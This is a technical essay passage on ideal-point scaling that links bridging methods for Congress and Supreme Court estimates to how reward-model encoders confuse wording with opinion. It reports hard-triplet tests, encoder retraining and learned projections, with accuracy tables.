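*Comparable Preference Estimates across Time and Institutions* (Bailey 2007) used bridging to place presidents, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices on one scale. The 2021 release of the data includes 42,415 positions that members of Congress took on Supreme Court cases, for example in legal briefs or tweets, and 175 roll calls on identical legislation in the House and Senate. Two votes can also help align the scale even if nobody voted on both. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 extended the 1964 Act, so Bailey requires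 the dividing point for the 1991 vote to be further left than the one for 1964.

Without bridges, a change in the items can look like a change in the people. If the dividing points of all cases move one unit to the left, a justice at 0 will vote as a justice at 1 would have voted before. The Martin-Quinn scores, another set of estimates for the justices, assume that the dividing points follow the same distribution every year. They place the Court at a conservative peak in the early 1970s, around the time it legalized abortion and banned the death penalty. Bailey's estimates suggest that the Court had moved right but was still fairly liberal, and that its cases had become more liberal.

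Bridging through items works only if the items mean the same thing to both groups. This is doubtful for citizens and politicians, even when they answer the same questions. *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites* (Jessee, 2016) shows that the standard way of scaling them together can produce misleading results, and develops a model to check how much the results depend on the scaling assumptions. *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?* (Lewis and Tausanovitch, 2013) concludes that joint scaling is not enough to show how close legislators are to their constituents.

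A model could make citizens look more moderate than they are if it assumes that a question separates them as sharply as it separates politicians. Suppose a question has its dividing point at 0 and separates politicians sharply ($b = 3$) but citizens only weakly ($b = 0.5$), because citizens' answers depend less on ideology. Under the roll-call formula, a citizen at 1 says yes 69% of the time. A model that uses the politicians' $b$ for everyone would place this citizen at about 0.17.

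### The encoder as a bridge

Chatbot users rarely judge the same items. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own questions, and each prompt in PRISM had only one annotator. PRISM also has an agenda effect, because after the first turn all responses come from the chatbot whose first answer the user preferred. Users who chose differently in the first turn then compare different kinds of response.

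A reward model can still place these users in one space, because its encoder gives every response a position. Doing so assumes that a difference between two embeddings means the same thing to every group. Suppose two groups both want friendly answers, but one reads informal language as friendly and the other reads it as disrespectful. The encoder gives an informal answer the same position for both groups, so the model may represent the second group as wanting less friendly answers. It may then rank answers wrongly for that group when a formal answer is also warm.

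A developer could test the assumption with pairs that both groups judged. They would estimate each group's ideal points from the items that only that group judged, then use them to predict both groups' choices on the shared pairs. Consistent errors in opposite directions would suggest a problem with the encoder, for example if the model always overestimated one group's liking for informal answers and underestimated the other's. Different choices alone wouldn't suggest one, because the groups may want different things. The developer could also check whether a separate metric for each group predicts new choices better than a shared one.

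Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, so such a test is possible wherever both groups saw the same responses. With ten annotators, the share choosing a response can have a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so the developer would have to combine many prompts. Comparing speakers of different languages is harder because a response and its translation are not quite the same item, and the encoder may map them to different points.

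### Similar wording and opposite opinions

An encoder can also misrepresent items for everyone. Blair and colleagues studied this problem on online platforms where people post opinions and vote on other people's. These platforms could use embeddings to predict whether someone will agree with a statement they haven't voted on. But developers mostly train encoders for tasks such as search, which reward placing texts on the same topic close together even if no one would agree with both.

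In one example, a participant argues that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. A second text reverses both claims by changing a couple of words, and a third expresses the original opinion in different words. The encoder Sentence-T5-XL places the original closer to the opposite opinion (cosine similarity 0.87) than to the matching one (0.82).

Blair and colleagues explain such errors by dividing each embedding into two parts at right angles to each other. One part contains what matters for preference on the topic, such as the writer's stance. The other contains everything else, including wording and style. Let $t$ be the participant's own text, $p$ the statement they prefer and $n$ the one they like less. Because the parts are at right angles and all embeddings have length one, the difference in cosine similarity is a simple sum:

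$$\cos(t, p) - \cos(t, n) = D_{\text{preference}} + D_{\text{wording}}$$

Each term is the difference in dot products within one part. In the example, the terms sum to −0.05, which could come from a preference term of 0.10 and a wording term of −0.15.

On real data the two terms usually agree, because people with the same opinion often use the same words. When the researchers sorted statements by similarity to each participant's own text, participants approved of the most similar fifth about 15 to 20 percentage points more often than of the least similar fifth. This doesn't show whether the similarity reflected opinions or only wording.

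To separate opinion from wording, they created 875 hard triplets from texts that participants had written. They had GPT-4o rewrite each text once with the same opinion in different words, and once with the opposite opinion in similar words. An encoder passes if it places the rewrite with the same opinion closer to the original than the one with the opposite opinion. They also measured how often each encoder correctly ordered two statements that a participant had rated, using 11 datasets with 1,462 participants in all. The table includes results for the same encoders after retraining.

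| Encoder | Real ratings, original | Real ratings, retrained | Hard triplets, original | Hard triplets, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| E5-large | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| MPNet | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

All four original encoders predicted real ratings better than chance but scored below 50% on the hard triplets. BGE-large chose the opposite opinion 94% of the time. Much of its apparent ability to predict preferences must therefore have come from wording.

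### Retraining the encoder

The first remedy is to train the encoder on more triplets of this kind. Blair and colleagues had one language model write opinions on 2,000 political and social issues, and another rewrite them as before. They trained the encoder with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the difference in cosine similarity as the score gap. For Sentence-T5-XL, 750 triplets and 46 training steps were enough.

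The method makes the encoder rely less on wording. If $\lambda$ is the weight on the wording term, the score gap becomes $D_{\text{preference}} + \lambda D_{\text{wording}}$. Ordinary cosine similarity has $\lambda = 1$. In the example above, reducing $\lambda$ to 0.5 changes the gap from −0.05 to 0.025, so the matching opinion scores higher. The researchers proved that any $\lambda$ in $[0, 1)$ gives a lower expected loss than $\lambda = 1$, provided that wording never favors the preferred text on average, whatever the preference parts are, and sometimes favors the other one. They stopped training early because the encoder could otherwise learn to treat similar wording as a sign of disagreement.

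A control experiment supports this explanation. When trained on triplets in which opinion and wording agreed, Sentence-T5-XL reached only 59.3% on the hard triplets and 67.0% on real ratings.

The gains on hard triplets were large partly because the same prompt and language model had produced the training and test triplets. But training on rewrites from other prompts or language models gave almost the same accuracy, so the encoder had not just learned one model's style. BGE-large and MPNet still failed most of the hard triplets. The gains on real ratings were modest, but they are a better guide to practical value. Retraining improved accuracy for 52% of participants and reduced it for 31%. It made almost no difference on the dataset closest to chatbot use, a survey about chatbot personalization.

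### Learning a projection from votes

The second remedy applies when people have already voted on statements about the topic. It leaves the encoder unchanged and learns a matrix $L$ that reduces each embedding to 20 coordinates. If $\psi$ is the embedding, a participant who wrote text $t$ gives statement $x$ the score

$$-\lVert L'\psi(t) - L'\psi(x) \rVert^2$$

This is an ideal-point model in which people's own writing determines their ideal points. The votes determine $L$, which controls which features of the text count toward the distance. A new participant can get a position by writing a few sentences, without voting.

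Blair and colleagues fitted a separate $L$ for each of the 11 datasets and tested it on participants it had not been trained on. They also tried three variations, all using the original Sentence-T5-XL.

| Score | Real ratings | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Distance after one linear map | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Distance after one nonlinear map | 73.5% | 66.5% |
| Distance, with separate linear maps for people and statements | 77.0% | 73.7% |
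| Dot product after one linear map | 77.9% | 73.3% |

The linear projection predicted real ratings much better than the retrained encoder did. It had an advantage because it used votes on the same topic, but it needed only about 50 triplets from a topic to outperform the retrained encoder. It also did well on the hard triplets without being trained on any. The original embedding must therefore contain the difference between the opinions, even though cosine similarity gives it too little weight. Applying the projection to the retrained encoder raised accuracy to 87.4% on the hard triplets but only to 78.0% on real ratings.

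The distance and dot-product scores were almost equally accurate on real ratings. They differed only on the hard triplets, much as a distance model and a direction model may differ only outside the usual range of responses. Blair and colleagues suggest that the squared-length term, which the dot product leaves out, may capture the quality of a statement. If so, the distance score's advantage isn't necessarily evidence that people have a best value.

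These results are encouraging for reward models with a learned metric, because they suggest that a model can learn from choices to ignore irrelevant features of a text. But most of the datasets concern political opinions, and each projection covers one topic. A general chatbot would need a metric that works across many topics, or enough votes to learn one for each.

### Positions from votes and positions from text

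In a roll-call model, a bill's text has no effect on its estimated dividing line. If opposite sides vote for two bills that differ by one word, the model can separate them easily.

An encoder can place a new response before anyone has judged it, which a roll-call model can't do for a new bill. But the position depends on which texts the encoder places close together. Training on choices can correct these placements only for differences that appeared among the responses people compared. If none of those responses were similar in wording but different in meaning, a new response that reverses an old one by adding "not" may get almost the same position, and therefore almost the same score.
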